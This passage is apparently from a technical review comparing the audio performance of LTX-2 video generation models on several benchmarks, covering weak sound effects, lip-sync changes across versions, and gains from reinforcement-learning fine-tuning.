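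All the models that generate speech do worse on sound effects than on speech, but LTX-2 has the widest gap in the table, at 38 points. Even the pipeline's specialized sound model does better on effects than LTX-2.

LTX-2's sounds are often clear but don't fit the scene. Its audio aesthetics score is close to Veo 3.1's, but it scores 36 out of 100 for audio realism, compared with Veo's 50. Audio realism covers unnatural noise and whether a sound matches the material on screen, such as metal, glass or wet concrete. Gemini's ratings are less dependable for audio realism. On a five-point scale, they differed from average human ratings by 1.42 points, while two human raters differed from each other by 1.04.

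Several parts of LTX-2 could contribute to weak sound effects. If people talking dominate the training clips, the model has had less training on sounds such as doors and engines. LTX-2 also generates voice, rain and traffic as one mixture, so a single audio token must represent all three in 128 numbers. The captions describe speech most clearly, and strong text guidance may favour it further. These explanations are inferences from the design, and Lightricks has published no ablation that tests them separately.

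Liu and colleagues describe a related failure in current models, where background sound is faint or missing when someone speaks. In the bus-stop clip, the rain might fade when the woman starts speaking. *Soundwich* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by generating layers of sound that the user can control separately. Its baseline, standard LTX-2.5, still generates one mixed soundtrack.

When Zhou and colleagues asked for music with particular notes, scales and chords, LTX-2 scored 5.8 out of 100. All 12 systems tested scored below 12, so this weakness is not specific to Lightricks. The models could imitate an instrument's sound, but the notes they generated had no connection to the prompt.

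Prompts with many events are also hard. In T2AV-Compass, LTX-2 failed on 80% of prompts that described four or more events in sequence, compared with 63% for Wan 2.6. LTX-2 is better suited to a short scene with one clear action than to a small story, even when the clip is well under 20 seconds, the length beyond which drift becomes a concern.

### What improved in LTX-2.3

Zhou and colleagues tested LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 on the same prompts. The average lip-sync error fell from 4.8 frames with LTX-2 to 2.0 with LTX-2.3, the lowest of the 12 systems tested. The production quality score rose from 6.84 to 7.11, which is consistent with Lightricks' report of fewer random sounds and dropouts. The speech content score hardly changed, at 86.7 against 87.1.

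The average error in general timing rose from 0.23 to 0.36 seconds. Lip sync and the timing of other sounds can evidently change in opposite directions. The total score rose from 56.6 to 60.0, but about three-quarters of that gain came from more legible on-screen text.

Liu and colleagues found similarly good lip sync in LTX-2.3. They tested 12 models on 439 prompts for a single shot, and the table gives some of the results.

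| | LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Veo 3.1 | Ovi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 100 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 62.3 |
| General timing error, lower is better | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Lip timing error, lower is better | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Match of lip shapes and speech | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Correct speaker, from 2 to 10 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
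| Correct words, out of 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Requested sounds, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Audio production quality, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Visual aesthetics, out of 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Of the 12 models, LTX-2.3 matched lip shapes to speech best, and it came third both for assigning lines to the correct speaker and for producing the requested sounds. Its result for requested sounds looks better than LTX-2's result for sound effects in T2AV-Compass, but the two benchmarks use different prompts and judges, so comparing them does not directly measure improvement.

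### Where LTX-2.5 gained and lost

In the same test, LTX-2.5 had a better picture, cleaner audio and more consistent faces than LTX-2.3, but its timing was worse on every measure. Its average lip error almost tripled. The gains and losses cancelled out, so the two versions got the same overall score.

The choice of model file may explain some of the loss. Diffusers loads the distilled LTX-2.5 by default, and that version has no cross-modal guidance to strengthen lip sync. If Liu and colleagues used it, the comparison would partly measure the effect of distillation. The new text encoder, video decoder and training data could also be causes. In *Don't Use LTX 2.5 For Music Videos! Stick To LTX 2.3*, a user who makes singing avatars reports the same decline and blames the text encoder, but doesn't test it separately.

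*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) reports a more favourable result for LTX-2.5, in a side-by-side comparison with Kandinsky's Pro model. LTX-2.5 did better on synchronization, overall audio quality and following the prompt for sound, although many comparisons were ties. Kandinsky did better on speech quality and overall visual quality. Kandinsky's developers had little reason to favour a rival model, which makes LTX-2.5's advantage in audio more credible. This result is compatible with the one from CAST-Bench, because LTX-2.5 may synchronize better than Kandinsky but worse than LTX-2.3.

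LTX-2.5 also performs poorly on clips with several shots. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 461 multi-shot prompts, and LTX-2.5 came last with 56.1, against 73.3 for Seedance 2.5. LTX-2.5 scored 0.49 out of 1 for producing the requested number of shots and 0.55 for speaking the correct words. Its lip-sync error was 9.6. If that is in frames, it is worse than random guessing within SyncNet's usual search range, so part of the error may come from trouble measuring faces across cuts. The low scores for words and shot counts do not depend on SyncNet.

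### Gains from further training

Additional training can improve synchronization without changing the transformer's design. *OmniNFT* (2026), the paper on the reinforcement learning method of that name, reports results for LTX-2 on JavisBench, a benchmark of 10,140 prompts from varied real-world scenarios (*JavisDiT++*, 2026).

| | Audio quality | DeSync, lower is better | JavisScore, higher is better |
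|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 5.20 | 0.57 | 0.192 |
| LTX-2 with GDPO | 5.52 | 0.41 | 0.185 |
| LTX-2 with OmniNFT | 5.72 | 0.27 | 0.220 |

GDPO, another reinforcement learning method, improved DeSync but slightly lowered JavisScore, so the evidence that it helped is mixed. OmniNFT improved both metrics, so its gain is more likely to be real.

*AV-GRPO* (2026) reports similar progress for LTX-2.3. Reinforcement learning raised the model's audio quality from 5.10 to 5.80 on JavisBench and its audio aesthetics from 3.32 to 3.63 on VABench, a benchmark with 778 items. Lip sync and DeSync also improved. If human viewers confirm these gains, at least some of the timing errors in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 come from how Lightricks trained the models rather than from a limit of the two-stream design.
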